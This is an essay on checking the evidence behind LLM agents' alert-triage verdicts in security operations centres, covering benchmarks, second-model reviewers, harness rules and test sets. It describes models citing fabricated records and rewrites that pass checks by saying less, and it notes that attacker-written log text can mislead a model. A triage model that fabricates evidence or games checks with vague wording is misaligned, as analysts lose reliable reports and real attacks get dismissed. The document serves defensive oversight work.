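The attacks in this test were unusually uniform. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from an attacker guessing the names of folders on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. The remaining five alerts came from two other kinds of activity, and AIDA missed four of those five.

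The detection rules made these attacks even easier to separate from normal activity. Two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks without a false alarm, for an F1 of 0.99. Comparing that program with AIDA wouldn't be fair, because nobody could have chosen those rules without knowing the answers. But it shows that an agent could do very well on this test by treating web errors as suspicious, without weighing any other evidence.

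AIDA's instructions also suit this kind of attack. They include a warning that the only sign of a scanning attack may be the request path or the name of the program making the request. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 separate alerts from the same four days. This is a reasonable way to develop a system, but the 3.1% miss rate may not hold for attacks that look less like web scanning.

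The researchers also ran AIDA on 337 alerts from a second recording with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but 20 attacks are few, and they did not run the other five approaches on this recording, so the results don't show how much of AIDA's advantage would remain.

The choice of model also matters a lot. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models. With the same AIDA setup on the 300-alert subset, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of the 54 attacks. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but raised about 31 false alarms. The rates for self-review might also be quite different with a newer model, so a SOC should measure them again with the model it uses.

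ALERT-BENCH, like the alert test by Rieger and colleagues, scores verdicts but not citations, so the 3.1% does not measure how many of AIDA's justifications contain false evidence. The saved transcripts contain the evidence needed to check each claim, so a later study could calculate a faithfulness score alongside the miss rate.

### A second model as checker

A program can confirm that Word started PowerShell, but it can't easily determine whether a rollout would explain the whole set of records. A second model can at least attempt this. It can also work without the first model's reasoning, which may help it detect a weak argument.

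Some evidence supports using a fresh context. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) placed 150 errors in 30 samples of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had a model look for them. Reviews in a new session reached an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the text. But a single review in the original session reached 27.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the new session's result. A fresh context seems to avoid some of the harm of repeated review, but the model did poorly in every condition.

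Repeating the review is unlikely to help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%. The suggested explanation is that the model became more confident in its existing mistakes.

Using a different model seems a better way to get an independent opinion, but different models often make the same mistakes. If each of two checkers misses a share *m* of the unsupported verdicts, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

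*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of unsupported verdicts. If their errors are independent, only 4% will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will get past both, and with a correlation of 1, the second checker will add nothing.

These numbers are only illustrative, but several studies found that the correlation is not close to zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer, which suggests choosing a checker from another company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers was better, those from different companies were about as correlated as those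 from the same one. That task is closer to reviewing a verdict than answering multiple-choice questions, the task in the main analysis of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, so a SOC shouldn't count on much protection from a change of company.

Review by a challenger model had little visible effect in the one test with live alerts. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis, describes a triage system that he tried on 60 alerts in a working SOC. A challenger reviewed 35 of the investigations, mainly those with severe alerts or uncertain verdicts. It changed four confidence scores and no verdicts. The reviewed investigations took about two minutes longer on average than the others, though this may be partly because the cases were harder.

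Zane still considers the challenger useful because it corrected some attack-technique labels and pointed out gaps that the first model then filled. That may be right, but the study has no comparison without a challenger. The unchanged verdicts are also hard to interpret because more than half of the alerts ended with a request for human review, which left fewer firm conclusions to overturn.

Giving a checker different evidence may help more than giving the same evidence to a different model. The five approaches in ALERT-BENCH all used GPT-4.1, yet 199 of the 225 attacks were escalated by at least one of them, while the best single approach caught 134. The model could evidently recognise many of the attacks it had missed when it investigated them differently. Escalating every alert that any of the five approaches escalated would be crude, since it would also send 143 benign alerts to analysts.

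AIDA's only missed attack in the second recording shows the risk of using checkers that can't run their own searches. The Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a longer scan, and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same limited evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. A required search of all requests from that source might have revealed the scan without relying on a model to recognize that evidence was missing.

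A second model reads the same log text as the first. Attackers can write some of that text, for example in a web address or a command, so a genuine record may contain words meant to mislead both models.

For WS-114, the program could reasonably run the record and query checks first, then give the second model the results instead of the original justification. The results would show that Word started PowerShell, that the service has no report on the script, and that nobody has checked the firewall. The second model would then have to cite records that support a harmless explanation, or state that there are none. The program could check any record it cited in the same way as it checked the first model's citations.

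## Deciding what happens when a check fails

The checks on the WS-114 justification support one claim and contradict three, and the other two are not checkable. The harness now has to handle the text, the verdict and the alert separately, because deleting a false sentence makes the text more accurate but doesn't reopen an alert that the verdict has already closed.

| Response | What it changes | Main drawback |
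|---|---|---|
| Remove the claim | The text | The verdict stands with less behind it, and nobody can see that |
| Mark the claim | The text | A busy analyst may read the verdict and skip the mark |
| Regenerate the justification | The text, and sometimes the verdict | The new text may avoid the check instead of correcting the error |
| Withdraw the verdict | The alert's status | The alert needs a new decision |
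| Send the alert to an analyst | Who decides | It takes analyst time |

A harness should usually combine these responses. Removing or marking a claim is enough only if the verdict would stand without it.

### When the reference goes and the sentence stays

Elastic's AI Assistant, a chat tool for security analysts, automatically removes citations that point to no content. The developer KDKHD (2025), in *[Security solution] [Ai Assistant] Citations improvement*, explains that the model sometimes adds such citations. The interface already hid them from users, but they remained in the response. Elastic merged a code change in April 2025 that removes them before the software saves the response.

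KDKHD describes removing the references, and the test for that change checks only that the reference is gone, so the sentence around it probably stays. If a triage harness did the same to claim 3, the justification would still say that a deployment job began at 09:12, but without "E9" after it. An analyst would then have no reason to look for E9 and discover that it doesn't exist. Anyone who later audited the saved text would find a claim without a citation, so the SOC's count of fabricated citations would fall even if the model invented as many as before.

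This is a reasonable fix for a chat tool, because readers can't use a dead link. A harness that closes alerts should also keep the original response. If the sentence containing the dead label stays, the harness should replace the label with a note such as "no such record".

Elastic's Attack Discovery is stricter. According to Elastic's release notes, it filters out a whole finding if the finding contains an alert identifier that doesn't exist. This removes the doubtful sentences too, but it would also discard a finding that grouped eleven real alerts with one invented identifier. That loss is tolerable if the eleven alerts are still in the queue. When the model is justifying the dismissal of an alert, dropping the whole justification is safe only if the harness also withdraws the dismissal.

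### Which claims the verdict depends on

A dismissal depends on a claim if, without it, the remaining claims would not be sufficient reason to close the alert. The WS-114 dismissal depends on the claim about the parent process, because its whole explanation is that a deployment tool started PowerShell. The name of the detection rule is usually incidental.

The harness should establish which claims the verdict depends on before it runs the checks. It can require the model to state its harmless explanation for the alert and list the claims that support it. If the harness asked only after a check had failed, the model could call the failed claim incidental and keep its verdict. The SOC should also have its own list of claims that always count for a given kind of alert. For an encoded command, these could be claims about the parent process and the outbound connections. If neither list shows whether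 a claim matters, it is safer to assume that the verdict depends on it.

An incidental claim can also become important once the program has retrieved the stored value. Claim 1, about j.lee's logon, adds little to the rollout explanation. But if the logon record had named an administrator who was on holiday, the correction would matter more than anything else in the justification.

| Result of the check | The dismissal depends on the claim | The claim is incidental |
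|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Withdraw the verdict and send the alert to an analyst with the stored value | Correct the claim, and keep the verdict only if the stored value raises no new suspicion |
| Not checkable because the citation is fabricated | Withdraw the verdict and send the alert to an analyst | Mark the claim and record the fabrication |
| Not checkable because the evidence is missing | Try another source; if none covers the claim, withdraw the verdict and send the alert to an analyst | Mark the claim and give the reason |
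| Not checked because the SIEM is down | Keep the alert open and repeat the check; send the alert to an analyst after a fixed time | Repeat the check later; the verdict can stand if the claims it depends on have passed |

The table covers dismissals. If the model called an alert malicious and one of its claims failed the check, the alert would stay open anyway. The harness should still correct the text and stop any automatic response that relied on the claim, such as isolating the host. In Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*, Oliver Rochford, co-founder of Aunoo AI, similarly suggests "circuit breakers" that halt automated responses when confidence drops, and more possible outcomes than a binary verdict. A withdrawn verdict needs such an outcome, because a system that offers only "malicious" and "benign" cannot record it.

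### When the SIEM is down

A check that fails because of an outage gives no information about the model or the alert. Waiting may help, though, unlike when evidence is missing. WS-114 will still send no network records tomorrow, but a SIEM that is down at 09:25 may be working again by 09:40. The harness should therefore repeat the same check and leave the justification unchanged. Asking the model to rewrite it during the outage would only encourage the model to avoid relying on evidence it can't reach.

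Partial outages are harder to recognise because the search still returns something. Elastic's store divides its data into pieces called shards, and its release notes list two recent fixes related to them. One search screen now warns analysts when results are incomplete because some shards timed out or failed. Detection rules now give a clear warning when a search reaches no shards at all, for example because the rule's owner lacks permission to read the data. A program that looks only at the returned rows would miss both warnings, and might report that a cited record doesn't exist when the shard that holds it has timed out.

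The checking software can also be at fault. Elastic's alert analysis workflow, which sends an alert and its context to a model, at one time failed to find related alerts if the original alert was in an older part of the index. In a single alert, a bug like this looks like missing evidence. It becomes visible when many unrelated alerts start failing the same check on the same day. The SOC should therefore watch the failure rate for each check and treat a sudden jump as an outage until someone finds the cause.

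If an outage lasts for hours, hundreds of alerts may reach the time limit together. The harness should then send the analysts one warning that the SIEM is down, with the waiting alerts listed by severity, rather than a separate warning for each alert.

### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

How much a SOC can rely on its analysts to notice an unsupported dismissal depends on how they respond when a model labels an alert harmless. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says few studies have examined how such signals affect escalation decisions. One good experiment exists, but it concerns reported emails rather than log alerts.

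In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees had reported as suspicious. He randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict for every email and could open its explanation. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. The third group saw them in the agent's order but didn't know the order came from an agent and saw no verdicts.

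The agent had made no errors on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. He took malicious emails, changed the verdict to "non-malicious", and attached an explanation from a harmless email on a similar subject. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one such error and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the first group that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were correct.

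| | Saw the agent's verdicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the attack that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Accepted the harmless email that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly passed harmless emails | 86% | 65% |
| Correctly caught attacks that the agent had flagged | 88% | 82% |

The first difference is large and very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001). Each analyst saw one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The planted emails don't seem to have been unusually hard, because the control group missed other attacks at about the same rate. Analysts were much readier to accept the agent's verdict that an email was safe than its verdict that one was malicious. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Analysts spent more time on the emails that really were malicious, and Bono concludes that they did not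 rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

The verdicts also helped analysts recognize harmless emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts called 14% of these emails malicious, compared with 35% for those who didn't. So a SOC that hid every benign verdict from its analysts would probably get more false alarms.

Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product. The analysts earned more for speed as well as accuracy, which may have encouraged quick agreement. Bono showed them the verdict and the explanation together, so we can't tell from the trial which one misled people. The planted explanations didn't obviously conflict with the emails, so reading them carefully might not have helped.

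Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) reports a larger benefit. Analysts using Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation product, finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and with 22% to 29% higher accuracy. The study had 148 participants and two alert scenarios, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*. An overall gain is compatible with Bono's result, because a product that is usually right can raise average accuracy while making its own mistakes harder to notice.

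### Why a failed check should not close the alert

Bono instead concludes from his trial that the agent should itself close the emails it judges benign. He argues that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, so there is little point in showing them. To test this with his figures, suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80 of them, the rate that his queues imitate.

| What happens to the emails that the agent calls harmless | Attacks caught out of 100 |
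|---|---|
| The agent closes them | 70 |
| Analysts review them and see the agent's verdict | 81 |
| Analysts review them and perform like the control group | 87 |

In all three rows, analysts confirm 88% of the 80 flagged attacks. The reviews in the second row catch about 11 of the other 20. Whether those reviews are worth the effort depends on how many harmless emails analysts have to read. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so 100 attacks would come with roughly 740 harmless emails. At 1.8 minutes each (Bono's table gives this in seconds, but the totals only add up in minutes), the reviews would take about 22 hours, or two hours for each extra attack caught.

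Reviewing every dismissal takes a lot of analyst time, and Bono attributes most of the agent's productivity gain to skipping that work. Checking the evidence reduces the work, because analysts need to review only the dismissals with a failed claim. But this works only if a failed check keeps the alert open. Elastic's alert analysis workflow, for example, has an option to close false positives automatically when the model's confidence is high, though Elastic later switched the workflow off by default for new workspaces. In a harness with such an option, a failed check on a necessary claim should override the confidence score, since the model may have been confident because of the false claim.

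A failed claim that an alert is malicious shouldn't close the alert as benign either. Suppose a model calls an alert malicious because VirusTotal flagged a domain, but the saved response shows no detections. That removes a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't explain what the machine was doing, so somebody still has to investigate.

The extra work is easy to estimate. If the model dismisses *D* alerts a day, a share *q* fails a check that matters, and an analyst needs *t* minutes for each, the cost in hours is

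*D* × *q* × *t* / 60.

In the university SOC, the eight test tickets took about 13 minutes each by hand and 8.5 with the agent. If a SOC dismissed 1,000 alerts a day and 5% failed the check, analysts would spend about 7 hours a day on the returned alerts with the agent's help, or 11 by hand. At a failure rate of 26%, they would spend 37 or 56 hours. Both failure rates are invented, and the times come from only eight tickets. A SOC can measure its own daily dismissals, failure rate and time per alert within a few weeks, before it starts returning failed alerts to the queue.

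Many teams have no spare hours for this. The Russian trade article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) cites a Vectra AI survey in which organisations reported receiving nearly 3,000 alerts a day and leaving 63% of them unprocessed. The figures are self-reported, and Vectra AI sells detection tools. Still, analysts may never review an alert returned to an overflowing queue, so the returned alerts need to be prioritised. I would put the contradicted dismissals near the top, because the program has found a stored record that conflicts with the reason for closing them.

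Some of the extra work is avoidable. If a hundred alerts a week come back because workstations send no network records, giving the harness access to the firewall's log may resolve most of them at once. Errors in the checks also send alerts back unnecessarily. But a SOC shouldn't reduce the work by accepting dismissals that fail a check. Tsegai and colleagues, whose AIDA system dismisses alerts only after a more extensive search succeeds, warn that the share of alerts sent to analysts has to be read together with the share of missed attacks. Merlin Gillespie of the security company Cybanetix similarly told Help Net Security that a fall in alert volume may mean the system is suppressing signals rather than detecting attacks more accurately.

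### How a rewrite can pass by saying less

An advantage of regeneration is that it needs no analyst. The harness sends the failed claim back to the model, the model writes a new justification, and the checks run again. Sometimes this works well. Given the new information that record E2 lists Word as the parent process, the model may change its verdict to suspicious. It may also keep the verdict and change the wording, as in this invented series of rewrites of claim 2.

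| Attempt | What the model writes | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The software-deployment agent started PowerShell." | Contradicted |
| 2 | "A signed Microsoft program started PowerShell." | Supported, since Word is one |
| 3 | "The activity is consistent with routine administration." | No field to compare, so the program may skip it |

The second version is true but more misleading than an obvious error would be. The third contains almost nothing that a record could contradict. If the program excludes vague sentences from the faithfulness score, a justification with one correct sentence about j.lee's logon and four vague ones scores 1/1.

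A harness that repeats the request until the text passes will keep the first version that does. This can favor vague text even if nobody intends it, because a vague version has fewer ways to fail. Suppose one rewrite in five is vague enough to pass without fixing the problem. After five attempts, the chance of at least one such version is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The numbers are illustrative and assume independent attempts, but they show why a loop without a limit is risky.

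Vague text can also persuade people. In Bono's trial, one of the agent's genuine explanations for a newsletter was that "the content aligns with legitimate marketing practices" and that the analysis found no signs of phishing. Sentences like these would fit thousands of emails. Bono's planted explanations were generic enough to reuse for different emails, and nearly half of the analysts who received them missed the attack.

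A harness can make rewriting safer by comparing the old list of claims with the new one. For every failed claim, the new version should contain a corrected value or an explicit withdrawal. If the model withdraws a claim that the verdict depended on, the verdict is withdrawn too, and the model must cite other evidence to dismiss the alert again. One rewrite is probably enough. The harness should save both versions, because passing on the second attempt is weaker evidence of a reliable model than passing on the first.

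### Hiding or showing the failed claims

Designers have to decide how much of a failed justification the harness shows the analyst with the alert. Bono's result is the best argument for hiding it. If false reassurance makes analysts miss more attacks, a withdrawn verdict should not be the first thing they read. Marking the verdict "contradicted" may weaken the effect, but Bono didn't test marked explanations. Gillespie has also seen the opposite effect, where a model's conclusion unsettled teams even when the underlying data suggested something more harmless.

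Hiding everything would keep the analyst from learning about E9, and a fabricated record is a good reason to look harder at the rest of the investigation. The check may also be wrong. If a program rejects an accurate claim because it misread a time zone, an analyst can spot the mistake only if both the claim and the stored value are visible. Gillespie says that investigations at Cybanetix improved when analysts retraced and validated the model's steps, which they can't do if the text is hidden.

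These arguments mostly concern different moments, so the display can satisfy both by showing information in the right order. The analyst should first see the alert, the corrected facts with links to their records, and a list of what nobody has established. Antipov similarly recommends showing the sequence of events, the original records and an honest list of what the system couldn't find out. The model's original wording and its withdrawn verdict can sit behind a link labelled "failed checks". The analyst can open it after forming a first opinion, and a reviewer measuring the model's errors can find everything there.

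This arrangement is an inference from Bono's trial. A SOC could test it with a similar trial in which half the analysts see the failed claims immediately and the other half see them only after a click. The returned alerts would include known attacks.

### What happens to the WS-114 alert

In the invented case, the SOC has a rule that the parent process and outbound connections always count for encoded PowerShell commands. The model's own list adds the deployment job, the script's reputation and the earlier runs as evidence of a routine rollout.

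| Claim | Result | Does the dismissal depend on it? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. j.lee's logon | Supported | No | Keep |
| 2. Parent process | Contradicted | Yes | Show Word as the parent process |
| 3. Deployment job | Fabricated citation | Yes | Search the deployment system's log |
| 4. Script's reputation | Contradicted | Yes | Show "no report on this hash" |
| 5. Earlier runs | Contradicted | Yes | Show 42 runs on two hosts |
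| 6. Outbound connections | Evidence missing | Yes | Search the firewall's log |

Claim 2 alone would be enough to withdraw the verdict. The harness reopens the alert, puts it near the top of the queue, and starts the two searches while it waits for an analyst. The analyst then reads something like this:

> Word started an encoded PowerShell command on WS-114 at 09:14 UTC, in j.lee's session. The threat-intelligence service has no report on the script. The same command ran 42 times last week on WS-031 and WS-077. It has not been established whether a deployment job was running or whether the script contacted an outside address. The model's verdict was withdrawn (failed checks: 5).

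Nothing in this text tells the analyst that the alert is harmless, and it names two other machines to examine.

The same rules give milder results for smaller faults. If the deployment agent had started PowerShell, the deployment log had confirmed the job, and only claim 6 had failed, the harness would first have searched the firewall's log. If that log covered WS-114 and the search found nothing, the dismissal would have stood with the narrower wording. If the SIEM had been down when the checks ran, the alert would have stayed open without a verdict until the harness could open E2.

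## Testing the checks before relying on them

A fault in the checking software can stay hidden for months. For example, a program that reads the wrong field when it compares parent processes might mark every claim about them "supported". The SOC would then see fewer failed checks and might conclude that the model had improved. To find such faults, the SOC has to run the checks on justifications whose errors it already knows.

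### Building the test set

The SOC starts with real justifications that an analyst has compared with the logs, claim by claim. It copies the records, query results and threat-intelligence responses they were based on into a separate test store, because the SIEM will eventually delete the originals. The benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues does this for whole investigations. It preserves the original timestamps and host names and keeps the correct answers where the agent can't search for them.

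The SOC should also test the checks on a minimum number of justifications from each detection rule. In that benchmark, three rules produced 981 of the 1,022 benign alerts, so a random sample from a similar queue would test the checks almost entirely on mail logins and routine network events.

A program then copies each justification and changes one thing in the copy.

| Change | Correct result of the check |
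|---|---|
| Cite a label that the harness never issued | Not checkable (fabricated citation) |
| Replace the parent process with another program | Contradicted |
| Change one or two digits of a hash | Contradicted |
| Bind the claim to a record from another host | Not checkable (record belongs elsewhere) |
| Replace the number of hosts with the number of events | Contradicted |
| Delete a host's network records from the test store, but keep the claim of no connections | Not checkable (no logs from this host) |
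| Rewrite a correct claim in an unusual format | Supported |

The test should include accurate claims in unusual formats: a time in UTC+1, an address with brackets around its dots, a hash in capitals, a host's full domain name and a number written as a word. Without them, a program could get a perfect score by rejecting every value that isn't written exactly as it is in the log.

The changed digits should sometimes be near the end of the hash, to catch a check that compares only the beginning. The substitute parent process should be a program that ran on the same host that morning, since a random word would be too easy to reject.

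An analyst still has to confirm that each changed claim is false. If j.lee had logged on to both WS-114 and WS-141, replacing one hostname with the other in a claim could produce another true statement. *FRED* (2025), a study of errors in financial text, used language models to insert the errors and found that systematic mistakes in the insertion were inevitable. It used three models to avoid depending on the error patterns of one, and drew the error types at random from a fixed list so that none would dominate. A SOC could do the same for changes in wording, but an ordinary program can alter a hash or a label.

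Inserted errors can also be easier to detect than real ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) examines detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with that of its source. When the false answers were made by swapping answers between questions, the detectors separated them perfectly from the correct ones. On a dataset of more realistic errors, the false-positive rate was 100%, because the false answers resembled correct ones in topic and style.

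A program that compares two hashes doesn't depend on meaning, so it shouldn't fail in this way. But the software that splits a justification into claims has to interpret ordinary sentences, and a real model may phrase an error differently from any that were inserted. The test set should therefore also include real errors. Some must come from analysts who reread justifications that passed, because the errors the checks caught can't show what they miss.

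### Scoring each kind of error

A single overall score can hide a kind of error that a check never catches. Suppose the test set has 100 errors of each of the six kinds, and a check catches all of them except the empty searches of missing logs. It scores 83% (500 of 600) but would accept claim 6 about WS-114 every time. This gap is dangerous because triage agents readily dismiss attacks after empty searches.

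*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* similarly reports three separate error rates: one for wrong amounts, totals and time order, one for made-up policy citations, and one for sentences that introduce facts not found in any of the cited evidence.

The SOC should report how many errors of each kind the check missed, how many correct claims it flagged, and what share of claims came back "not checkable". The last figure is needed because a program that always answered "not checkable" would never accept a false claim or contradict a true one. That answer is correct when the log is missing, but not when a correct claim has a record behind it. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, describes a benchmark called ANAH that also labels contradictory and unverifiable statements separately. ANAH has another label for sentences with no factual content, which would suit vague phrases such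 as "consistent with routine administration".

A SOC should report the median delay the checks add and the delay that 95% of checks stay under, because a few slow checks can hold up alerts for a long time. Stellar Cyber's *Understanding Alert Auto Triage Performance*, a guide to a commercial triage product, attributes part of the delay in the slowest 5% and 1% of cases to outside threat-intelligence services, so the SOC should also run the test once with those services slowed down.

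### From test rates to daily work

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 justifications with six claims each, and 2% of the claims are false. That makes 120 false claims among 6,000. If a check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the true claims, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| True claims | 59 | 5,821 | 5,880 |

About 65% of the flags are right (108 of 167). If the errors are independent, 11.4% of the justifications contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.98⁶). The check would flag at least one claim in about 156 of the 1,000 justifications, and in about 52 of those, all the flagged claims would be true.

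The share of right flags depends heavily on how common false claims are, even if the check itself stays the same.

| False claims | Caught | Missed | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11 | 1 | 60 | 15% |
| 2% | 108 | 12 | 59 | 65% |
| 10% | 540 | 60 | 54 | 91% |

In a test set where half the claims are false, about 99% of the same check's flags would be right. That figure would mislead anyone planning analysts' work. The SOC should combine the test's rates of missed errors and false flags with the share of false claims in its own justifications.

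To estimate that share, analysts have to compare a random sample of claims with the logs. Finding no errors is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share *p* of all claims is false, the chance of finding none in 300 independent claims is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If analysts check a sample of 300 claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nearly 6% of six-claim justifications would contain a false claim. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, analysts would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors.

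Each of the 300 claims should come from a different justification. Claims from the same investigation may share a mistake, so taking six claims from each of 50 justifications would give less information.

The same arithmetic applies to the inserted errors. A check that catches all 30 altered hashes in a test could still miss up to 9.5% of such errors. With 150 examples and no misses, the limit is about 2%.

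### Why agreement on verdicts is not enough

Vendors of triage products often publish how frequently the model's verdict matches an analyst's. According to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*, Stellar Cyber's agents reached the same verdict as people 99.7% of the time in 124-day customer trials. CrowdStrike reports more than 98% agreement between its triage model and its own experts.

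These figures are a poor measure of whether the evidence is accurate. Suppose all 1,000 alerts in the calculation above were harmless, and both the model and the analysts classified them that way. Agreement would be 100%, but about 114 of the justifications would still contain a false claim. The model might later use the same kind of false claim to dismiss a real attack.

The analysts may not have judged independently either. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* describes a screen that shows the model's verdict and findings and lets the analyst confirm or change the verdict. If a false "harmless" verdict misleads the analyst, as happened to many analysts in Bono's phishing trial, the missed attack counts as agreement between the analyst and the model. Analysts can optionally give a reason when they change a verdict, but the documentation describes no separate rating for the evidence. An analyst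 who confirms a correct verdict therefore has no obvious place to record that the model gave a wrong reason for it.

The number of alerts the 99.7% covers is also uncertain. Help Net Security reports that 8,047 alerts were closed as false positives and that these were 64% of the verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts. Stellar Cyber's announcement applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts in the trials, which would mean nearly 89,000 closures. The published counts fit the smaller total much better. If that is right, about 9% of the alerts received a verdict that could be checked for agreement.

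Elastic's security team uses a similar measure for its own SOC, comparing the model's verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the case. Elastic says this "verdict correctness" rose from 60% to 92% after the team gave its agents more context, including how analysts had closed earlier cases under the same rule. The added context probably helps with triage, but it also lets a model match the analysts' verdicts without much evidence. In Elastic's example of a rule with 48 false positives in 50 alerts, a model that always answered "false positive" would agree with the analysts 96% of the time.

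Elastic gives analysts an optional field for cases where the verdict was right but the summary "went in the wrong direction". A required field would be more useful for measuring evidence quality. The team has added a button that closes a case and marks the model as correct in one click, so agreeing is the quickest response.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) scores verdicts and evidence separately. It has 794 test cases based on 129 real incident patterns, and it credits an investigation only if it produces concrete forensic evidence beyond the alert. The Amazon Web Services agent tested in the paper recognised 97.1% of the real attacks, rejected 73.4% of the false alarms and found an average of 5.67 new pieces of evidence per case. These scores show whether an agent investigated or only repeated the alert. A SOC would still need to count the false claims among the agent's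 statements, because a justification can contain five useful findings and one invented record.

### Elastic's evaluation rubrics

Elastic has published more detail than most vendors about how it evaluates its models. In a 2025 article, it describes a rubric (a list of questions or rules for grading an answer) for Attack Discovery. A language model compares each answer with an expected response and decides, for example, whether the summaries are "at least partially similar" and describe the same incident. Elastic would drop a prompt whose accuracy fell below 85%.

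Measuring how similar summaries are to expected responses can show whether a new prompt produces better summaries overall, but it is too loose for checking evidence, because a summary with one wrong digit in a hash would still be very similar to the expected one. Language models also wrote the expected responses, and people accepted them if they seemed good enough, so a wrong parent process that a reviewer overlooked would count as correct.

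Elastic's *AI Agent evaluation* adds stricter tests. Ordinary code compares the alert identifiers in the answer with the expected ones, and another test checks whether a generated query does the same thing as the reference query. The developers set the required improvement before each experiment and check whether other measures got worse. Their Attack Discovery examples include 22 attack scenarios but only 3 benign ones. A system that wrongly reported an attack in a third of benign cases would pass all three benign examples about 30% of the time.

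A newer test by Elastic comes closest to measuring evidence. The developers place a simulated intrusion in a working Elastic system and give each model the same 21 tasks, such as triaging an alert or looking up a hash. They record every tool call with its arguments and result. A person or a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the models' names. An answer that lacks the tool calls its task required can't score above 6.

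The hash in this scenario belongs to EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus products deliberately flag, so VirusTotal's verdict is stable and nobody has to handle real malware. But the hash is well known, and a model could recognise it and correctly write "malicious" without a lookup. The missing lookup would show up in the recorded tool calls but not in a comparison of verdicts.

A maximum of 6 makes sense for ranking models, but a SOC testing its evidence checks should count a reported lookup that never ran as fabricated. Elastic's grade also combines answer quality with tool choice, so it doesn't show how often a model called the right tool and then misquoted the result.

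Elastic's handling of failed runs is worth copying. Elastic counts errors and timeouts separately from quality, so a crash still appears in the report but doesn't lower the quality score. Before each run, its software displays the number of alerts in the test data and waits for approval, because using the wrong dataset would corrupt the scores without causing an error.

### When to accept the checks, and when to test again

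The checks should first run for a few weeks without changing any alerts, so that analysts can compare the results with their own work. Elastic recommends a similar trial before a SOC lets its alert analysis close anything automatically. The SOC should set its limits before it sees the results. The numbers below are starting points, not established standards:

- The program reports every invented label as a fabricated citation. This takes only a lookup, so one miss means there is a bug.
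- For each other kind of error that could support a dismissal, it misses none of at least 150 examples.
- It never marks a claim "supported" because of an empty search of a missing log.
- It flags none of 300 correct claims in unusual formats.
- Analysts have enough time for the alerts that false flags and "not checkable" results would return to them.
- At least 95% of checks finish within the SOC's time limit, including when the threat-intelligence service is slow.
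- If the program crashes, the alert stays open.

The SOC should repeat the test with fresh justifications when the model or prompt changes, because the model may phrase its claims in ways the program can't split correctly. It should also repeat the test, using newly collected records, after a change to the harness, the SIEM's schema or the extraction of fields. When someone adds, removes or reconfigures a log source, the SOC has to rerun the tests of empty results for the affected hosts. If a threat-intelligence service changes its categories, the SOC also needs to retest how the program translates them. A sudden rise or fall in failed checks is another reason to test again, even if nobody knows of a change.
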